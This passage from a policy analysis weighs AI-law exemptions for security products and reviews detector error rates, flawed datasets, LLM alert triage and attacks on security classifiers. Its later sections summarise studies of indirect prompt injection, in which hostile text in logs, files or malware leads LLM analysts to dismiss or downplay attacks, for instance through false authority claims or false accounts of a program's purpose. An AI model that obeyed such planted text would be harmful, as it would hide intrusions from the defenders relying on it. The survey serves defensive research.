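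Colorado's exemption is broader, but its record is thinner. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the people who spoke at a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, four days after the bill was introduced. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Data Industry Association, Consumer Reports and several labor and research groups asked for amendments. None of the listed speakers represented a security company, though security companies may have made their case in writing or in private. The summary does not mention the security exemptions or explain why the legislature dropped the proviso.

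### The argument in five premises

The various supporters each give part of a case for the exemptions. Put together, the case has five premises:

1. Security products are routine tools whose behavior is well understood. California's agency suggests this when it calls the listed technologies common programs.
2. They make no important decision about a person. This is Richardson's main reason for exempting spam filters, and the idea behind passive computing infrastructure.
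3. Their errors do not cause physical harm and are easily undone. Supporters mostly leave this unstated, but they need it wherever a law aims to protect safety as well as fair treatment.
4. AI duties would slow defenders or inform attackers. Lee makes the first claim about existing privacy law, and Crenshaw makes a version of the second about fraud scores.
5. Other law already covers the products. California's agency used a similar argument about bias when it answered that existing law already prohibits unlawful discrimination.

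An exemption doesn't need all five reasons. If a tool never affects a decision about anyone, a law on such decisions has nothing to protect people from, and it doesn't matter whether notices would slow defenders. If the tool does affect such decisions, supporters of the exemption have to justify taking a protection away from someone. They can argue that the protection would damage security, that other laws offer a comparable one, or that mistakes are easy to correct.

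The type of exemption determines how much they have to prove:

| Type of exemption | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Listed tools, with a proviso | Very few. The proviso checks premise 2 in each case, provided that it covers every important influence on a decision. A law on physical safety would also need premise 3. |
| Listed tools, no proviso | Premise 2 for every use of every product on the list, and premise 1 so that lawmakers can rely on this in advance. Where premise 2 fails, the case rests on premises 3, 4 and 5. |
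| Purpose exemption | Depends on the law. The EU's exemption for cybersecurity components needs mainly premises 3 and 5. Colorado's needs premise 2 on a narrow reading, and also premises 4 and 5 on a broad one. |
| Relief from one duty | Premise 4, and only for that duty. Withholding a fraud signal requires a reason to think that attackers could use it. |

An exemption list without a proviso needs the most support. It makes a difference only where premise 2 is false, as when an antivirus alert contributes to a dismissal, so its supporters must defend exempting the software in those cases.

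Premise 1 also matters more for an unconditional list. Lawmakers who write "firewall" into a statute exempt whatever vendors sell under that name for as long as the statute stands, so they have to assume they know how firewalls behave now and will behave later. With a proviso, they don't need to be right about this, because a firewall that began to make decisions about people would lose its exemption.

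The argument can hold for one product and fail for another. When a company's spam filter puts a newsletter in the junk folder, the decision is unimportant and the recipient can move the message back. Exempting a login model that locks an applicant out on the night of a deadline is harder to defend. The employer can unlock the account in the morning, but the applicant has already missed the deadline, so the case for exempting the model depends on premises 4 and 5.

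The case for exemption can also hold for a product under one law and fail for the same product under another. Suppose a firewall protects the computers that control a town's water pumps. It makes no decisions about anyone's job or loan, so exempting it doesn't weaken a law like Colorado's. But if it wrongly blocked an operator's command to a pump, it might endanger people. An infrastructure safety law could exempt it only if premise 3 were true of that firewall in that place.

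Some of the premises also weaken each other. If other law already requires a vendor to test its product and keep records, as premise 5 implies, similar duties under an AI law should add less work, which weakens the claim in premise 4 that those duties would slow defenders. Supporters who rely on both premises have to show that the duplication is itself a serious burden. Premise 1 also weakens premise 4, because a vendor that understands its product well should find it fairly easy to document. Neither point removes the concern about informing attackers, but that concern supports keeping certain details secret more directly than exempting a whole product.

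## How machine learning detects intrusions and malware, and how often it errs

The case for the exemptions starts from the premise that security products are routine tools whose behavior is well understood. They are routine, and engineers know how they work in general. But an exemption list without a proviso, like Colorado's, depends on the stronger claim that somebody can predict how often a given product will be wrong on a given network.

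### From network traffic to an alert

A learned intrusion detector starts from packets, the small units in which computers send data. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen describe how developers prepare packets for a model in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. Software groups the packets into flows, each normally one complete connection between two machines. It reduces each flow to a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as how long the connection lasted, how many packets one side sent and the average time between them. The model receives only these numbers, so no amount of training will let it distinguish an attack from a harmless download that produces the same ones.

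Training and scoring then work as they did for the clerk's attachment. Each flow in the training data is labeled "harmless" or with the name of an attack, and the finished product raises an alert if a new flow scores above a threshold. In a malware detector, the features might describe which functions a program calls.

Developers typically choose the threshold by comparing how different settings perform on test data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that the chosen setting can perform very differently on a real network, because real traffic is varied. A vendor can therefore describe every step of this process accurately and still not know what error rate a customer will get.

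### Known attacks and unusual behavior

A detector trained on labeled attacks looks for activity that resembles them, whereas an anomaly detector flags departures from what it has learned is normal. Axelsson wrote in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that anomaly detection might catch previously unseen attacks and insiders who misuse their legitimate access. Its drawbacks are the computing power it takes and the risk that an intruder could gradually train the system to accept malicious activity as normal.

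Unusual activity is also often innocent. A clerk who downloads three years of invoices at midnight may be stealing them or preparing for an audit. In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why anomaly detection, though popular with researchers, was seldom used in practice. Arp and colleagues credit them with identifying a "semantic gap", meaning that a detector flags unusual activity but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson also criticized the unrealistic baselines researchers used for comparison.

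Models have improved greatly since 2010, but a better model doesn't close this gap by itself. Even a perfect measure of how unusual the clerk's download was would not explain why it happened. A person or program would still have to check the calendar to see that the download was for an audit.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are real. That 2% is the detector's precision, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

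precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of events that are malicious (0.00002), d is the detection rate (0.99) and f is the false positive rate (0.001). The term p × d represents the true alerts and (1 − p) × f the false ones. Because p is so small, false alerts outnumber true ones unless f is tiny too:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
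| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Catching more attacks hardly helps. If the detector in the example caught all 20 malicious events, its precision would still be 2%.

The example follows one by Axelsson, who assumed an office with a few dozen users, a million log records a day, and two attempted intrusions that left about ten records each. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. The consequences depend on how many false alarms people will tolerate, which nobody had tested in computer security at the time. Axelsson instead used studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

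People often overlook this effect because the same detector looks excellent on other measures, such as the 99.9% of events it classifies correctly. A detector that never raised an alert would score even higher, at 99.998%, because it would misclassify only the 20 attacks. The EU AI Act's duty to declare a high-risk system's accuracy would therefore be of little use to a buyer if the vendor declared only this kind of figure.

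Precision also varies with where a detector is used. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious range from about 6% to 19%. If 10% of the files a detector checks are malicious, the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate give a precision of about 99%. Even a vendor that has measured both rates perfectly may be unable to tell a customer what share of alerts will be real, because that depends on how often the customer is attacked.

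Products can greatly lower their false positive rate by combining evidence before raising an alert. Many organizations feed alerts from several tools into a central system, which warns an analyst only if it finds related events that fit together. However, the result then depends on how each customer has configured the system.

### Malware changes after training

The calculation so far assumes that a detector's error rates stay fixed. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much they change over time. It used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two well-known academic detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Each detector was scored by its F1, a single number that combines precision with recall (the share of malicious items that a detector catches). A perfect detector scores 1.

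Researchers usually split their samples at random into a training set and a test set, so the model trains on some apps that are newer than those in the test, including close relatives of the malware it has to find. Tested this way, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Pendlebury and colleagues then trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, because a detector in real use has to judge apps newer than its training data. DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. Averaged over the two years, DREBIN caught only 48% of the malware.

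A detector's score also depends on the share of malicious samples in the test. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious, many times the share that users encounter.

Retraining helps, but the new apps must be labeled first. When the researchers retrained the models every month on every new app, 71,988 in all, DREBIN averaged about 0.82 and MaMaDroid 0.68. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand, so labeling all of these apps would take 900 days. When only the 5% of apps that the model was least sure about were labeled, or about 45 days' work, DREBIN reached 0.78 and MaMaDroid 0.62. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

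These were research prototypes. A large antivirus company has far more data and can retrain much more often, so its products probably decline less between updates. But a detector's reliability still depends on continuing maintenance, which an exemption for "anti-malware" does not require. In Colorado, a product is exempt even if its vendor stopped retraining it two years ago.

### Flaws in the published tests

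Lawmakers who wanted to know how well learned detectors work would probably turn to published research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 machine learning papers from the leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the model had some access to information it would not have in practice, such as data from the future. In more than half, the systems were tested only in a laboratory.

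The reviewers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied all agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

Arp and colleagues tested how much the mistakes matter. In one experiment, they trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores, a mixture that can easily arise when researchers sample from public collections. DREBIN caught 96% of the malware. One of the strongest signs it used to recognize a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so it had partly learned which store an app came from. When both groups of apps came from Google Play, it caught 85% of the malware. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem.

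In another experiment, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through a set of neural networks. They used a recording, released by Kitsune's developers, of a small network during an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. They compared Kitsune with a simple rule that raised an alarm if the number of packets in a ten-second window was outside the normal range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

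They argue that the test was too easy to show whether a complex model was worth having, because the recorded attack was unrealistically conspicuous. A real infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, so they do not suggest replacing Kitsune with a packet counter.

#### The CICIDS2017 dataset

Much of the research on intrusion detection uses the same few public datasets, so a fault in one can affect many papers. One of the most popular, CICIDS2017, contains over 2.8 million labeled flows. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity produced it by recording five days of traffic on a test network with simulated users and staged attacks.

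Engelen and colleagues examined how the institute had built the dataset and found errors at nearly every stage. When two machines end a connection, each sends a closing message. The institute's software ended the flow at the first message and counted the leftover packets as a new flow with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The institute had also labeled flows by address and time alone, so a connection from the attacker's machine counted as an attack even if the attacker sent no data through it. One of the staged attacks, meant to overload a web server by holding connections open, used a faulty tool that told the server to close them.

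The researchers rebuilt or relabeled more than 20% of the flows. Detectors trained on the corrected data then achieved the best results yet reported for this dataset. The errors had made detection look harder than it was, at least in this test, so faulty data does not always inflate a product's scores. Readers of the earlier scores could not have known whether they were too high or too low.

Other researchers found more faults. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and attacks that the institute carried out but did not label correctly. Clausen, Aspinall and Joosen manually checked the most commonly used public datasets and found many errors in how the makers processed the data, simulated attacks and assigned labels.

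Researchers have since released repaired versions, which *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists, but the original is still in use. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls the original a top standard and cites studies with accuracy above 98%. A more careful experiment, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), used a corrected version and also removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. That left 1.7 million flows, of which only 104 were web attacks and 11 exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. About 84% were harmless, so a program that labeled every flow harmless would be about 84% accurate.

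### What analysts see

In a large organization, analysts in a security operations center (SOC) receive the alerts and decide which ones to investigate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Only two said they used tools based on machine learning, so most of the complaints were presumably about conventional products.

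The figure in the title came from one interviewee, and later writers have relied on it too heavily. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of language-model agents for handling alerts, cites the study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%", alongside industry estimates of 40–45%. The survey respondents gave widely different figures: one said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. These figures also measure the share of alerts that are false, which differs from the false positive rate. In the worked example above, 98% of the alerts were false although the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless events.

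Interviewees also said that most of their "false positives" were what one called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it looks for but the activity is legitimate. Many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, for instance, and their intrusion detectors keep reporting it. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that counting these as false alarms makes the technology look worse than it is. That is fair, but a product that works as designed can still leave someone to review and dismiss nearly every alert.

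Too many alerts can cause people to miss a real one. Before the retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013, its new malware detector had raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also turned off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because security operations centers that don't trust their alarms don't want software to act on them.

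Analysts aren't a perfect standard of comparison either. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) on real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases but could seldom give a correct reason. The exact percentage means little with only 12 people from one center, but their difficulty giving reasons suggests that even people who handle these alarms for a living often can't explain them.

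### Language models that sort alerts

Vendors and researchers are now trying to use language models for this sorting, known as triage. A triage agent receives an alert, searches the organization's logs for related events, and either dismisses the alert or sends it to an analyst. In principle this could help close the semantic gap, since the agent can look for an innocent explanation, which a score doesn't provide.

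In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity on a company-like network, including an attack in several stages, through working security software. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack, and used them to compare five common ways of organizing an AI agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

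The investigation records help explain why. Agents often dismissed an alert after searching for related activity and finding nothing, although a badly chosen search also finds nothing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having the agent check its own work led to more wrong decisions. In one approach, this review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

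Tsegai and colleagues then designed a different arrangement, called AIDA, with three agents. One gathers evidence and commits to an answer, another challenges that answer without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. With the same model and the same alerts, AIDA missed seven of 225 attack alerts (3.1%), and about 95% of the alerts it sent to analysts were real. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a center with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 daily.

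Reorganizing the agents produced this large improvement without a better model. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models are much more capable, so the failure rates of the five earlier designs are a poor guide to what current products miss.

The result depends on how common attacks are. In the sample, 18% of alerts belonged to an attack, and AIDA wrongly passed on about 1.2% of the harmless ones. Suppose it kept the same error rates in a center where only one alert in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 alerts, it would pass on about 97 real ones and 116 false ones, for a precision of about 45%. Analysts would have only about 213 alerts to read instead of 10,000, but more than half of them would be false.

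The test was also fairly narrow. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two stages of one attack, in which the intruder scanned a website for hidden pages and known weaknesses. AIDA missed all three alerts from another stage, though three are too few to judge by. It missed only one of about 20 attack alerts in a second recording with different attacks, but that recording came from the same family of datasets. The study did not include a test on a working company's network.

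AIDA's performance varied unpredictably with the underlying model. On a set of 300 alerts, its F1 was 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, and 0.717 with GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times as large. With Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.098, which is close to useless. A vendor could therefore change a product's behavior drastically by swapping models, without changing its name or interface or losing the exemption.

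Other recent results are encouraging but rest on few cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognized all the real attacks in one set of alerts and dismissed 46 of 50 false ones. On alerts from CICIDS2017, GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false ones and recognized four of five real attacks, an accuracy of 97.1%. Because the set had only five attacks, GPT-5's miss rate in practice could easily be much lower or higher than one in five. The smaller GPT-4o-mini dismissed only 14 of the 30 false alerts.

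### The reply that rules err too

Defenders of the exemptions can reply that rule-based tools also make mistakes, and that nobody proposes to regulate those tools as AI. The evidence supports the first point. The 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used came mostly from handwritten rules, and 1,022 were harmless. One rule, which reports successful logins to a mail server, raised 433 of them. One of Alahmadi's interviewees had a customer who sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

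There is also no good evidence that learned detectors err more often than rules do, so a law that singled them out for making more mistakes would lack support. Fair comparisons are scarce. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes one in which a language model outperformed fixed rules, but it used only six invented alerts, and the rules did worse because they missed one. Arp and colleagues' packet counter beat Kitsune, but on a recording that they considered too easy.

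But the premise is that people understand the tools, and rules are easier to understand than learned models. The furniture seller's analyst knew why the alarm kept sounding and could predict that it would sound at the next sale. Someone who reads a rule can usually work out what it will do on another network. An analyst can't see why a learned model produced a score unless its developers add a way to explain it. Arp and colleagues recommend such methods for finding shortcuts like the Google Play address, but acknowledge that the methods have limitations. Language-model agents write out reasons that an analyst can check, which is more useful than a score alone, but a plausible reason may rest on a search in the wrong place.

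The advantage is only a matter of degree. Some of Alahmadi's interviewees complained that conventional intrusion detectors were black boxes too, and a customer who can't see a vendor's rules is little better off than one who can't interpret a model. These interviewees also complained that rules based on internet addresses stop working when attackers change addresses.

The premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense. Engineers know how learned detectors work and how they fail, but they can't reliably predict how often a particular detector will err on a network where nobody has tested it, or whether last year's error rate still holds. Testing the detector on the customer's own traffic, and again after every major update, would supply much of this knowledge, which can't be inferred from the product's name or its presence on a statutory list.

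The fact that rule-based tools also err is a reason to treat them and learned models alike, but lawmakers could do that by exempting both or neither. It doesn't support the premise, and it only makes an unconditional list of exemptions harder to defend. The argument works better for an exemption with a proviso, which doesn't depend on this premise.

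## What published attacks on security classifiers show

Testing a detector on a customer's own traffic shows how it handled past traffic, but attackers decide what it will receive next. Unlike a model that forecasts electricity demand, a security classifier has opponents who want it to fail. People who write malware, phishing emails and spam can often find out whether it will miss their work before they attack anyone.

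A high detection rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files and an attacker prepares 100 versions of one program. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real versions resemble one another, so their chances aren't independent. But an attacker who has bought a copy of the product can keep testing versions in private and send only one that the product misses.

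Researchers classify these attacks by when they happen. Poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a classifier. Evasion happens after training and means altering a harmful input so that the classifier lets it through. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, treats both as optimization problems. In evasion, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the classifier most confident in the wrong answer. Outsiders can test evasion more easily because they need only the finished product.

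### Altered numbers and working files

An attack that succeeds on a file's features, the numbers that a learned detector scores, may be useless in practice, a problem examined by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Write z for a malicious file, φ(z) for its features and g for the classifier. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the numbers such that

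g(φ(z) + δ) = harmless

A problem-space attack has to produce an actual file that the classifier labels harmless and that still does its damage. An attacker can't simply turn altered feature values back into a program, and one edit to a program usually changes several features at once.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the malicious behavior must survive it, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and ordinary cleaning software must not undo the change. Much published work ignores these conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against learned models in six years, of which roughly 40 concerned malware. Many of those altered only the numbers that represent a program to the model, rather than the program itself.

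*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and covered malicious PDF files, is the early landmark. It assessed several common kinds of classifier using the model's gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each feature. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the basic attack had little success against neural networks, but a refined version was highly successful when the attacker knew everything about the model. The work was partly intended to help designers choose sturdier models.

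Pierazzi and colleagues went further and altered malicious Android apps while keeping them working. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to train DREBIN, the academic detector, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both detectors. Both classified every altered app as harmless, and altering an app usually took less than two minutes.

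That 100% success rate excludes apps on which the researchers' own software crashed, and they checked only that altered apps would install and start, without testing every function. Few criminals know a detector's exact internal weights. The experiment shows that working evasive malware can be produced in bulk, but it doesn't measure how often criminals would succeed against a product whose internal workings they can't see.

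### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built on a neural network. Its researchers worked from outside Cylance, but they had studied the product's engine and model and so knew far more than a casual attacker. They reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

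Three days after the disclosure, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), disputed the researchers' word "universal" and said the method bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added controls against tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also pointed out that the product had other defenses, such as controls on scripts and memory. That is a reasonable objection to the headline figure, which counts files the model misjudged rather than infected computers.

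The most useful assessment came from a third party, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates reports of software flaws. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass a success rate of about 85%, while Cylance's internal figure was 50%. The center said that at either rate, attackers would need little effort, and unsophisticated ones could use the flaw without rewriting their malware. It expected the patch to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find. But it did "not expect an easy solution", because the flaw reflected a general weakness in machine-learning models, and the model's remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering.

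Cylance told the center that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. Both statements can be true if Cylance meant only the published method. A customer who read only Cylance's statement would probably have concluded that the whole problem was fixed.

### Public contests

Contests let many attackers try the same target under known rules. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2019, contestants had full access to three malware-detection models, and many evaded all three at once, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft Sponsors 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* (2020). Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced a successor that also invited people to submit defenses.

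In 2021 the organizers added a phishing track, and the network security company CUJO AI built its target models, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). Contestants couldn't see inside the models and tried to use as few queries as possible. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* names the winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, who needed 320 queries. The third-placed team needed 608 but submitted its solution first.

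*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports those query counts and notes that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. They did not need machine learning to beat the model. However, the contests used models without the other layers of a commercial product, and the contestants were specialists who could devote weeks to the task.

### Text written for AI analysts

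Language models have given attackers a new way to evade detection. A model that investigates alerts or explains suspicious files has to read text that the attacker wrote, and the attacker may use that text to steer it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Someone who probes a company's website writes part of the website's log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes how attackers likewise get their own text into cloud logs, by choosing names and details of requests that cloud services record word for word. It warns that an agent might repeat an attacker's version of events in its report or use its tools outside the investigation.

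Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first public case of malware that contained an instruction for AI tools to report no malware. Someone uploaded the sample anonymously in June 2025. The instruction failed when the researchers tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis. The program looked half finished, so its author may have been experimenting.

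Later attempts are more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that the company links to North Korea with high confidence. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages, apparently meant to make an AI analyst abandon or refuse its work. SentinelLABS also lists two other recent cases from attacks on software supply chains. It reports no test of whether the messages worked. The attackers may not have needed them against conventional tools, since no static engine on the malware-scanning site VirusTotal detected the sample a month after its upload.

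#### Hostile text in logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) placed hostile text in synthetic security logs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, analyze them. They assumed an attacker who could send traffic to a public server but had no login and couldn't see the model's instructions. Each condition included 120 malicious log entries.

Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority did so in 68% of cases when the model had no special protection. Text that imitated trusted output corrupted 96% of summaries, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless. A monitoring system that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries.

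The model and logs used in this study limit what it can show about current products. The study also shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. Its simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that crude orders would succeed 92% of the time.

A newer study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), tested attacks on a simulated company modeled on Google's published infrastructure. Fixed instructions hidden in the logs almost never changed a verdict. An attacker who could see each verdict and try a new cover story did better. Without any hostile text, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks, and Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28. Of the remaining attacks, the attacker got Flash-Lite to dismiss 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 dismissed 17%, all on the first try, and three more tries brought no further success. In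 a real company, an attacker would seldom learn whether an internal system had dismissed an alert, so it would be harder to adjust each new attempt.

#### Hostile text in files and web pages

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on files. It added a false account of the program's purpose to each of 50 malicious Windows files, without changing what the programs did, and allowed the attacker one attempt per file. Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original files as malicious, but it classified 30 of those as harmless after the false account was added. Direct orders changed none of the 35 classifications. The effect was weaker on Linux malware, where 16 of 40 files were classified as harmless.

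Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 Windows files harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a milder verdict than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15. These numbers overstate the attack's effect because the researchers chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated at least nine of its 25 only "suspicious" before anyone altered them. A milder verdict can still matter in a busy security center, where staff handle the most serious cases first.

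Phishing detectors have the same weakness, since a web page can contain text that the model processes but a visitor never notices. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art models were vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. For AI agents in general, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on model family and training than on capability, so buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer in a security product.

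### What real attackers do

Much of this research may have little to do with ordinary crime. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include people from Meta and the antivirus industry, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

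Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, and few events reach the deep learning models in the last layer. The system delays its response, so a spammer gets little feedback and may not know which layer caught a message. An attacker who fools one model may therefore still be caught by another layer.

Two papers on network intrusion detection make a similar case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or query it freely, and that network features depend on one another too closely for an attacker to change them arbitrarily. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that many such models change as their owners retrain them. Both cite Apruzzese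 and colleagues to show that real cases are lacking, so they don't independently confirm it.

Canale reports some measurements in their favor. Published evasion methods that needed no knowledge of the model worked on at most 1% of files against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Methods with full knowledge of the model worked on 2.6% to 16.8% of files, depending on how much the attacker could add.

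The absence of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful evasion produces no alert to record. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their answer. Their phishing data shows that learned detectors struggle with low-effort, familiar tricks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could use trial and error instead of gradients.

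Their argument also applies less well to language models, because misleading one requires a plausible story rather than mathematics. Anyone who already writes convincing phishing emails has that skill.

Layering detectors helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If two detectors each miss 10% of altered files, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but up to 10% if the same alteration fools both. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of 39 files after the change intended to fool language models. Defender doesn't interpret the false account, but the change happened to disturb the patterns it looks for.

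That result also suggests that older methods are no safer. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, a post by the organizer of the 2019 contest, argues that learned models are much less brittle than signatures, which small changes to a known file can defeat. Elastic has an interest in making this claim because it sells security software, but the claim fits how signatures work. Evasion, like ordinary errors, is a reason to test all kinds of security products.

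### Defenses and what they cost

Most defenses reduce evasion without ending it, and some catch less ordinary malware as a result. The costs are often harder to find than the benefits:

| Defense | Effect on attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened version of DREBIN, tested by Pierazzi and colleagues | Every altered app still got through | Caught 69% of unaltered malware, compared with 90% for ordinary DREBIN |
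| Model in which added features can only raise the suspicion score, as Pierazzi and colleagues report | Stops evasion that relies on adding features | Detection rate 13% lower on average, and many false positives |
| Instruction to distrust a file's claims about itself, tested by Choi and colleagues | Malicious files judged harmless fell from 29 to 15 of 35 | Unknown, because the test used only malicious files |
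| Rule limiting which alerts Flash-Lite may dismiss, tested by Canale | Attacker's success within eight tries fell from 56% to 30% | False alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day |

Customers using the hardened version of DREBIN would have lost a fifth of the detection rate and gained little protection. Its designers had measured its strength by how many features an attacker had to change, but Pierazzi and colleagues found that changing more features took hardly any more work.

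Defenses that combine several methods work better. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the entry that won the defenders' part of the 2020 contest. The entry used different kinds of classifier together with a defense that took earlier submissions into account, and it resisted a variety of attacks from independent contestants.

For language models, the simplest measure is to warn the model that the text is untrusted. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, warnings combined with limits on the model's answers cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. But restricting the model to a few fixed answers raised the success rate of false authority claims from 15%, with the warning alone, to 33%.

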